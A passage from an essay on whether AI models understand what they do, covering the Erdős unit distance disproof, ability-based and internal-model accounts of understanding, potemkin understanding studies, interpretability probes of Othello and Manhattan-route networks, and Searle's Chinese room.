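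A mathematical result from May 2026 is a much harder case for this view. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid does slightly better than a fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, or more exactly that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, which The Decoder describes as about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

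*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and traces which of its ideas were new. The grid works because we can treat numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, as points in the plane. Some of these numbers, such as (3 + 4i)/5, are exactly one unit from zero, and any two points that differ by such a number are one unit apart. The model used larger number systems that contain many more such numbers.

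Number theorists already knew how to build an endless series of suitable number systems, and had used such series to pack spheres and design codes. A central counting step also resembles earlier work. The new parts were the use of number systems that grow without limit in this problem, and two lemmas that turn such systems into sets of points. The model's written reasoning includes the conclusion "Number fields deserve a closer look", based on the idea that the best arrangements might need enormously complicated numbers and that this might be a source of counterexamples.

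If "only recombines" means that a model repeats stored answers with small changes, this result refutes the claim, because there was no known disproof to repeat and most experts probably believed the conjecture. If it means that the proof combines existing mathematics in a new way, the claim is largely true, but the same is true of most proofs by people, so it is hardly a criticism.

Chollet's claim is more specific. He holds that models fail on problems without a direct equivalent in their training data. A defender could reply that sphere packing is close enough to the unit distance problem to count as an equivalent. But unless the defender says in advance how close is close enough, no result could refute the claim. A better reply is that the textbook describes a limit on what networks can do "on their own", whereas a reasoning model writes and revises a long text before it answers. On this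 reading, the claim can still hold for a single pass through the network, but not for the reasoning models that people use.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the same central approach. This makes a lucky accident less likely, but the experiment took place after OpenAI's announcement, so it is independent evidence only if Gemini's training data predate the announcement.

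OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so we cannot tell from this one success how often such a model succeeds. We also cannot tell from the proof alone whether the model could explain why larger number systems help, or adapt the method to a related problem. Many mathematicians would ask a student to do both before agreeing that the student understood the proof.

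## Understanding as what a system can do

On an ability-based account, understanding a proof consists in having abilities such as being able to explain it or adapt its method to a related problem. These abilities are not merely signs of something else in a student's head. On this account, a machine that has them also understands the proof, whatever goes on inside it.

Huili Chen and colleagues apply this idea to LOOK-UP and EQUATION, their two programs for predicting how far an object falls. LOOK-UP, the table of past observations, got the higher score, but an account that considers only abilities can still favour EQUATION. Suppose the table has entries for whole seconds up to five, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.7 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. EQUATION would easily win a test made up of new times, so we can conclude, without looking inside either program,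 that it understands falling objects better.

A programmer could improve LOOK-UP by letting it average neighbouring entries. For 2.5 seconds it would then return 31.9 metres, only 4% too much. It would still fail when asked about ten seconds, so the choice of new cases matters a good deal.

On this account, understanding is a general ability, not a benchmark score. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely mean that a model understands only the items on a benchmark. They usually take the score as evidence of a more general ability.

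### The case for judging by abilities

People already judge one another's understanding by what they can do. An examiner finds out whether students understand mechanics by setting them problems, not by studying how their brains work. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They argue that it is unclear why understanding could not come about through a mechanism unlike ours, in reply to critics who say a language model cannot understand anything because it only guesses the next word.

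They also reject the traditional view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Knowledge has to be true, but scientists often understand things using models they know to be false. EQUATION's formula is one such model, since no object falls through air exactly as it predicts. Someone can also know many facts about a phenomenon without understanding why it happens. In their view, this person lacks the skill of using the facts.

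There is also the practical argument that a system's design can be a poor guide to what it does. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recalls that vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, an important forerunner of the account, identified the meaning of a word with its use. Later writers extended this idea to understanding, arguing that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires a particular representation in the head.

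Another philosopher, James Woodward, suggests a more demanding test. People often describe understanding as "seeing" how things are connected, and Woodward explains this metaphor as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" The answers can show whether someone knows only that two things go together or also knows how one depends on the other. For example, anyone who has noticed that a falling barometer precedes storms can predict a storm, but someone who knows only this may not realize that pushing the needle down by hand would leave the weather unchanged.

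Versions of the ability-based account differ in which abilities they require. The table gives one test item for each of four common candidates.

| Ability | Test item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | How far does a dropped stone fall in 2.5 seconds? | About 30.7 metres |
| Explain | Why does it fall further in its second second than in its first? | Gravity keeps increasing its speed |
| Answer counterfactuals | How far would it have fallen in two seconds on the Moon? | About 3.2 metres, because gravity there is about a sixth as strong |
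| Transfer to new cases | A ball released on a smooth ramp rolls one metre in the first second. How far has it rolled after three? | Nine metres, because the distance again grows with the square of the time |

EQUATION passes only the first of these tests. It takes a time and returns a distance, so it cannot explain anything. It also cannot answer the question about the Moon, because its value for g is fixed. If understanding requires all four abilities, neither program understands falling objects, though EQUATION is closer. A physics student with EQUATION on a laptop could answer every question, but then the student would be the system that understands, or perhaps the student and the laptop together.

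Barman and colleagues arrange abilities of this kind in three levels. An agent first needs relevant information, which testers can check with questions such as "What is the charge of the electron?" It then has to explain things, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. At the highest level, it has to answer counterfactual questions, such as how the time per bounce of a weight on a spring would change if the spring were stiffer. According to a standard formula, making the spring four times as stiff halves the time. The formula doesn't cover what would happen if the spring broke, so the agent also has to know when the formula stops applying.

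They propose combining such questions into a shared Scientific Understanding Benchmark for people and machines. Experts in each field would write the questions and limit online access to the answers, and an independent group would supervise the project. The proposal includes no test results. One of the four proposers, Henk de Regt, has begun working with others on whether such a benchmark is possible, according to the November 2025 podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* from Brain Inspired.

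In 2022 Krenn and colleagues suggested that a machine has scientific understanding if it can teach a student so well that a referee finds no difference in quality between the student's explanations and the machine's. Barman and colleagues point out that a bad teacher and a confused student could pass by being equally wrong. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, and test the teacher separately.

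They argue that understanding does not require specific mental representations, yet their first condition for understanding a phenomenon is having "a sufficiently complete representation" of it. They accept correct answers about the phenomenon in place of the representation, but a critic could fairly ask why the condition mentions representation at all.

### A machine that looks up every answer

LOOK-UP fails on new times because its table is too small. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table with no gaps. The number of different strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that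 begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

The machine can respond sensibly for an hour to anything anyone types, so it would pass Turing's game and any test of understanding that fits into an hour of typing, including all four items in the table above. But Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block wrote about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but his argument works equally well against the view that understanding is just the ability to give good answers.

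Block thinks our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that only echo someone else's intelligence. He tells a story to answer the objection that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning that includes what happens inside a system. In the story, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop admiring his chess, without changing what we mean by intelligence.

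He does not require machines to work as people do, and his argument excludes only one way of producing good answers. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism.

Defenders of the ability-based account have several replies. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a human to implicit knowledge of that language. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the evidence against the machine's intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the nature of its internal processes. For example, the machine has nothing more to say after an hour. Block answers that programmers could in principle build a machine for a test of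 any given length. That is true, but each such machine would fail a longer test, whereas a person's ability to converse has no built-in limit apart from tiredness and death.

The table would also be too large for anyone to build. If the questioner can choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, there are 10^90 possible sequences of questions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, and on those terms he has a good case that right answers alone do not constitute understanding. But his argument hardly weakens right answers as evidence of understanding. A system that handles a long and unpredictable conversation is almost certainly not looking up whole conversations, because the table would not fit inside it. Language models cannot contain such a table, since they do not have room even for most of their training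 text.

### What a limited test can show

Real tests contain far fewer questions than Block's machine could answer, so testers must infer an ability from a sample of answers. EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum very well. Chen and colleagues ask whether we should credit it with understanding falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, since its correct answers fit both descriptions.

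Reynolds compares this problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined until later. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations alone which word to apply to the next one. Similarly, a high score on legal questions may reflect general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions when the relevant text is supplied, or familiarity with the patterns in questions from certain sources. More questions of the same kind may not show which, so a tester would have to set a task on which these explanations predict different results, such as a memo that requires finding and comparing current sources.

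A wrong answer can also mislead. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do in suitable conditions, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on HiToM, a multiple-choice benchmark about what characters in a story believe. When the researchers removed the answer options, the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rose sharply. The models had been looking for the most likely option instead of working out the answer. Their original scores therefore understated their ability to follow the story, although a list of options would probably not confuse a person who could follow it.

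This kind of defence could excuse any failure unless we can check it. The HiToM experiment suggests asking the same question in a different format to see whether the failure disappears.

Performance can also exceed competence. Chen and colleagues note that top models overfit popular benchmarks and then perform poorly when testers change the data slightly. They cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

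Human results are not a neutral standard for either kind of error. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows in a case study that human bias can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has criticised comparisons with an idealised human who never makes mistakes. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) calls it odd to set reasoning models problems that most people could not reason through without errors. These are good reasons to give people the same test before drawing conclusions from a machine's mistakes.

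### Potemkin understanding

We usually infer a lot from a little when we talk to people. If someone says it is raining, we assume they know about weather, as the philosopher Cheryl Chen points out in the Harvard Gazette. Exams rely on similar inferences. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why these inferences work for people but may not work for machines.

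Their explanation is that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one well-chosen question is enough to expose it.

To make this exact, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant text. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of texts, S, such that for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

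if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: that its syllables go 5-7-5, that they go 5-8-5, or that any three-line poem will do. A 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because only people with the correct view, 5-7-5, reject it. But a machine might accept only 5-7-5 poems that contain no comma. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, but it would also reject every haiku with a comma. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the elaborate façades known as Potemkin villages.

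Their definition of understanding is ability-based, since f = f* requires only the right verdict on every text. A machine like Block's, with a stored verdict for each text, would satisfy it. The argument is therefore an objection to inferring one ability from another when the test-taker is a machine, not to the ability-based account.

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They also asked the models to decide whether examples fitted a concept, generate examples under set constraints and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The table shows how often the models failed at these tasks after defining the concept correctly.

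| Task | Answers collected | Published potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 2,030 | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model that guesses gets a rate of 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not. Failure rates varied widely. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to generate a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. But each of these results rests on at most eleven answers.

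Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether nine models gave consistent answers. They asked each model for examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one fitted the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, and those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, about 1.5%. A consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would not produce these conflicts, so such ideas cannot explain all of GPT-4o's errors.

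The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. The post concedes that people would probably fail less often than the models, but it understates how often the models failed at generating and editing. It halves all the failure rates, although the researchers had doubled only the rate for classification.

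The researchers anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is hard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would do so only 35% of the time. The analysis is better evidence that the models were unreliable than that they lacked the concepts altogether.

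### How far newer models have closed the gap

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models. Even the older results suggest that some of the problem was temporary, since o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples. But reasoning did not help with everything. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without extended reasoning, but failed more often at editing (a rate of 0.52 against 0.36).

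Reasoning models did worse on another of the tests. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and then graded its own answers. By this measure, o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But the models were instructed to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so strict marking or ambiguous questions may explain some of the disagreements.

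To disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a model had to apply definitions from number theory correctly throughout a long and original argument, not just recite them. By 2026, then, "can define a concept but not use it" is clearly wrong as a general description of the best models.

Uneven failures are the harder part of the problem for anyone who judges understanding by ability. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A person who can prove new theorems can almost certainly follow a simple story, with or without multiple-choice answers, but we have to check whether a model can. A law firm that wants to use a model for leases should therefore test it on leases, including some with missing pages and contradictory clauses, even if the model has already passed a bar exam.

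## Understanding as what a system contains

We can find out whether a model can handle unusual leases by testing it on them or by looking inside it. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system represents or computes internally, and right answers are only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues note that EQUATION and LOOK-UP could give the same answers over a limited range of falls, although only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Such internal differences help predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tested.

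The language model BERT is a real example. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a benchmark in which the test-taker reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements are that stealing a car is a felony and that it is not. BERT scored nearly as well as people. Another research group then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they changed the items to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the original score alone, but anyone who knew how BERT chose its answers could have.

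Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own inner state. These models include knowledge of causes, which lets people work out what would happen if something changed, test their ideas by acting on the world and explain things to others. The models also tend to become more compact. For example, Ptolemy described the planets' motions with circles upon circles, Kepler with ellipses, and Newton with gravity.

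In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether language models build anything like human concepts, or whether huge sets of correlations could serve the same purpose. If correlations can, they are willing to consider calling the result a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

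They also wrote that the models of early 2023 lacked the abilities that concepts give people, such as robust generalisation and counterfactual reasoning. That now looks dated, since models have proved new theorems. But their question about what is inside the models is still worth asking, and researchers now have better ways to investigate it.

### Four conditions for understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, David Freeborn defines understanding as a relation between a system and some property of a target. The system understands the property to the extent that it meets four conditions. One of his examples is a physics student who predicts how many nuclei in a sample of radioactive barium will be left after a given time.

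| Condition | The student's case | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target | The student has a law of decay | Lucky guesses |
| The model tracks the property without memorising it | The law works for any starting number and any time | A list of past counts |
| Stable "bridge principles" link the model to the target | N stands for the expected number of nuclei left, and t for laboratory time | A formula that is not about anything |
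| The system can use the model to derive approximate answers | The student calculates the number | Answers that only an outside investigator could extract |

The student's law is that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left, or

dN/dt = −λN

where λ is a constant that differs between substances. It follows that N = N₀ × e^(−λt), where N₀ is the starting number. This form of barium has a half-life of about 2.55 minutes, so λ is ln 2 / 2.55, or about 0.27 per minute, and about 250 of 1,000 nuclei are left after 5.1 minutes. The law is an idealisation, since nuclei decay at random, but Freeborn requires only that a model be adequate for the purpose at hand.

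In a neural network, the bridge principles include the rules that turn words or game moves into input numbers and the rules that turn output numbers into answers. Freeborn counts these rules as part of the system only if the system's developers fixed them in advance, they run automatically, and they contribute to what the system can do. Without this restriction, an investigator could later invent a translation scheme that made almost any machine seem to predict eclipses.

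The definition doesn't require consciousness, language or the causal knowledge that Mitchell and Krakauer emphasise. Freeborn treats causal understanding as a more demanding kind, in which a model must predict the effects of interventions. In the usual notation, P(storm | low needle) is the probability of a storm when a barometer's needle is low, while P(storm | do(low needle)) is the probability when someone has pushed the needle down.

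### Why understanding may be fractured

Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet his conditions, but usually piecemeal. He illustrates this with the orbit of Mars, using sixteenth-century observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. One network learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date, in effect fitting a curve to the observations. It picked up real regularities, including the times when Mars appears to move backwards, but nothing in it represented an orbit.

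In another version, the learned numbers had to describe an ellipse around the Sun. This system put the eccentricity, which measures how stretched the ellipse is, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. It also got the period right, at 687 days. However, Freeborn had built in Kepler's idea that the orbit is an ellipse, so the system only had to find the measurements. He accepts that one can dispute how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

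His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that, without such help, a network tends to end up with a patchwork of rules that each work locally. He lists several symptoms. The network's internal variables usually don't match the natural variables of the subject, and it uses many local rules where a few general principles would do. A small, irrelevant change to an input can cause a different rule to apply. Some rules hold only in the training data, and the factors behind an answer are often so mixed together that the network can't reuse them separately.

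Freeborn suggests that patchworks are common because large networks have plenty of room for them, training finds them easily through small improvements, and there is little pressure to reorganise once the predictions are good. Addition in Claude 3.5 seems to be an example. To add 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92 while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. By contrast, a child who has learned to carry the one uses a single procedure for all such sums.

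The hypothesis is difficult to refute, because Freeborn allows exceptions and thinks much human understanding is piecemeal too. A physicist catching a ball probably doesn't use Newton's laws. His account of the exceptions is more testable. He expects a network to find a unified rule when the subject has a simple one, the network can represent it, and training penalises complexity.

### Three kinds of understanding

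*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding and, for each, cites findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity, or "feature", in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It was most active only when the bridge was present, so it did not represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

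State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. In a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, while Jordan's name activates the feature for basketball and suppresses alternatives. A system can also understand a changing situation in this way, such as the position in a board game.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It showed grokking, like the networks that learned modular division, and Nanda and colleagues found that it had come to treat numbers as rotations. For 55 + 71, it turns 55 steps around a circle of 113 steps and then another 71. That makes 126 steps, one full turn and 13 more, and 13 is the right answer. The network scores each possible answer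 c to the sum a + b roughly by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times the angle goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one step scores 0.998, which is almost as good. With k = 10 it would score only 0.85, but an answer that is wrong by 11 steps would score 0.99. Adding the scores for several values of k leaves the right answer clearly ahead. The network used five.

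A complete table of these sums would have 12,769 entries, and the network replaced it with one short procedure. Beckmann and Queloz connect this with the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2018 proposal that understanding consists of compressing information into a useful form. His account explains why a good theory seems to involve more understanding than a list of its predictions. Freeborn holds that compression is necessary but not sufficient, since a rule that identifies cows by the grass behind them also compresses its data.

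Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from stored text and crude shortcuts to general rules. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to its content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Because a right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that a model understands whatever it gets right. Even if researchers find a good mechanism, the model may not rely on it next time.

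### Reading a network and changing it

To find out whether a network represents something, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one piece of information from the network's internal activity. They collect this activity for many inputs, label each input according to whether the feature in question is present, and train the probe to predict the labels. Then they test it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

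score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activity numbers, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score means "present". If w is (3, 1) and b is −4, activity of (2, −1) gives 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the probe reports that the feature is there. Activity of (1, −1) gives −2, so it reports that the feature is absent.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A suitable classifier could locate jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, yet nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

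An intervention answers this objection more directly. The researcher leaves the input alone, changes the internal activity that seems to represent something, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the system's answers follow the altered activity, they depend on it. Freeborn's fourth condition requires a system to use its model, and only an intervention tests for that.

### A game board inside a network

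In the game of Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can change many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from such lists. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to propose legal moves almost every time. When they removed every game that opened with the move C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data, the model could still do this in games with that opening, so it could not have been recalling them.

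Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many errors, but slightly more complex ones were wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A common objection is that a probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it failed. Most of what the successful probe read must therefore have come from the original network's training.

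The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. It did so even for positions that no legal game can reach, so it could not have memorised moves for them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda and two colleagues, explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained with these labels read the board almost perfectly. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher was looking for the wrong variable.

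Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions the probes had found for each square, the directions formed a grid much like the board. But Li and colleagues had seen a weaker and more jumbled version of this pattern with probes trained on randomly transformed lists of moves, so the probing method may produce some of it.

Later work has both strengthened and complicated the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. But the original network also uses shortcuts. Some of its units track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage, and near the end of the game the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board. So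 even this network, probably the best-known example of an internal model, fits the description of a patchwork.

### A street map inside a network

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about networks trained on taxi routes. They used the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some networks on the shortest routes between two points, some on shortest routes varied to mimic traffic, and some on random routes. Each network predicted the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal.

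Vafa and colleagues show why this proves little with the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that keeps no record of the board and chooses a column at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore designed tests that checked further ahead. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and should distinguish between routes that end at different ones. The networks did badly on these tests. The researchers also drew the maps implied by the predicted routes, and these maps contained streets that could not exist and flyovers across other streets. The networks got lost when the researchers forced them to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having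 recovered the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and found that this was wrong for the network trained on random routes. They recorded that network's average activity at each intersection, then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the average closest to the network's current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

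To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one, they edited the network's activity to indicate the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been correct from the other intersection. It never did so without an edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the edit indicated random intersections.

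Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to interference, which would explain how a network with a good map could produce such a bad one. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. In the test that produced the broken map, the typical destination was 32 moves away, whereas training rides began nine moves from their goal. When the taxi is late in a long ride and still far from its destination, the signal for its position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can interfere. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

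If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal should help. When the researchers strengthened it after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on rides with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so this fix solves only part of the problem.

The networks trained on shortest routes are a different matter, as the results from Beckmann and colleagues show.

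| Training | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered by probe | Rides without illegal turns | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random routes | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random routes, narrower network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random routes, narrower network, also predicting its next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

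The original verdict seems right for the first two networks. The network trained on varied shortest routes was the same size as the larger one trained on random routes, so size does not explain the difference between them. Beckmann and colleagues think the choice of training routes matters most. Shortest routes rarely take a taxi the wrong way, so training on them does little to teach a network what lies there.

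The last network in the table uses a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). That study also found that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. It kept its test routes within the range of the training routes, so that a failure to plan a long journey would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

### How good the internal model has to be

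These experiments leave open how accurate an internal model must be to count as adequate. The larger network trained on random routes has an almost complete map of Manhattan and uses it, but fails on more than a third of rides with detours. Freeborn says that adequacy depends on the purpose. The map is adequate for choosing a legal turn on a familiar kind of ride, but the system is not adequate for driving a taxi through a city full of roadworks. He gives no threshold, however, so two researchers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the network understands Manhattan's streets.

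Beckmann and colleagues ask how well a network represents the streets, keeps track of its position, identifies legal turns and heads towards its goal, rather than whether it has a world model. A network can do some of these well and others badly. The networks trained on shortest routes, for instance, had a usable representation of the direction of the destination but hardly any map. This approach doesn't give a single verdict, but it makes it clearer what to repair. Anyone who still wants a verdict can specify the purpose and the required accuracy before running the test.

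For most subjects it is also hard to say what a correct internal model would look like. Researchers can compare a network's internal activity with the truth for Othello, which has 64 squares, or Manhattan, which has a street map, but there is no comparable map of English contract law. Freeborn therefore leaves language models for later work and divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether they have an adequate model of language, including its grammar and the relations between meanings. The second is whether a model of language also gives them a model of the things people use language to describe.

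## Whether understanding needs contact with the world or experience

A model trained only on text can describe coconuts correctly without any contact with one. Some philosophers and linguists hold that such a model cannot understand coconuts, however well it answers questions and whatever internal model it has built. Chen and colleagues describe two conditions that people add to accounts of understanding based on abilities or internal models. The first is a suitable history, meaning that the system's abilities or internal model must come from contact with the thing to be understood. The second is experience, meaning that the system must feel something.

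### The Chinese room

The most famous argument of this kind is in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). The philosopher John Searle was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer whether he ate it much as a person would, even though this isn't stated in the story. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

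Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in Chinese writing that, unknown to him, includes a story and questions about it. The rules tell him which characters to hand back, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

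According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy agrees that the person in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks that the process the person carries out does, if certain other conditions hold. This seems a good reply, because a process can have properties that the thing running it lacks. For example, when a laptop imitates an old games console, the imitated console can crash while the laptop keeps running normally.

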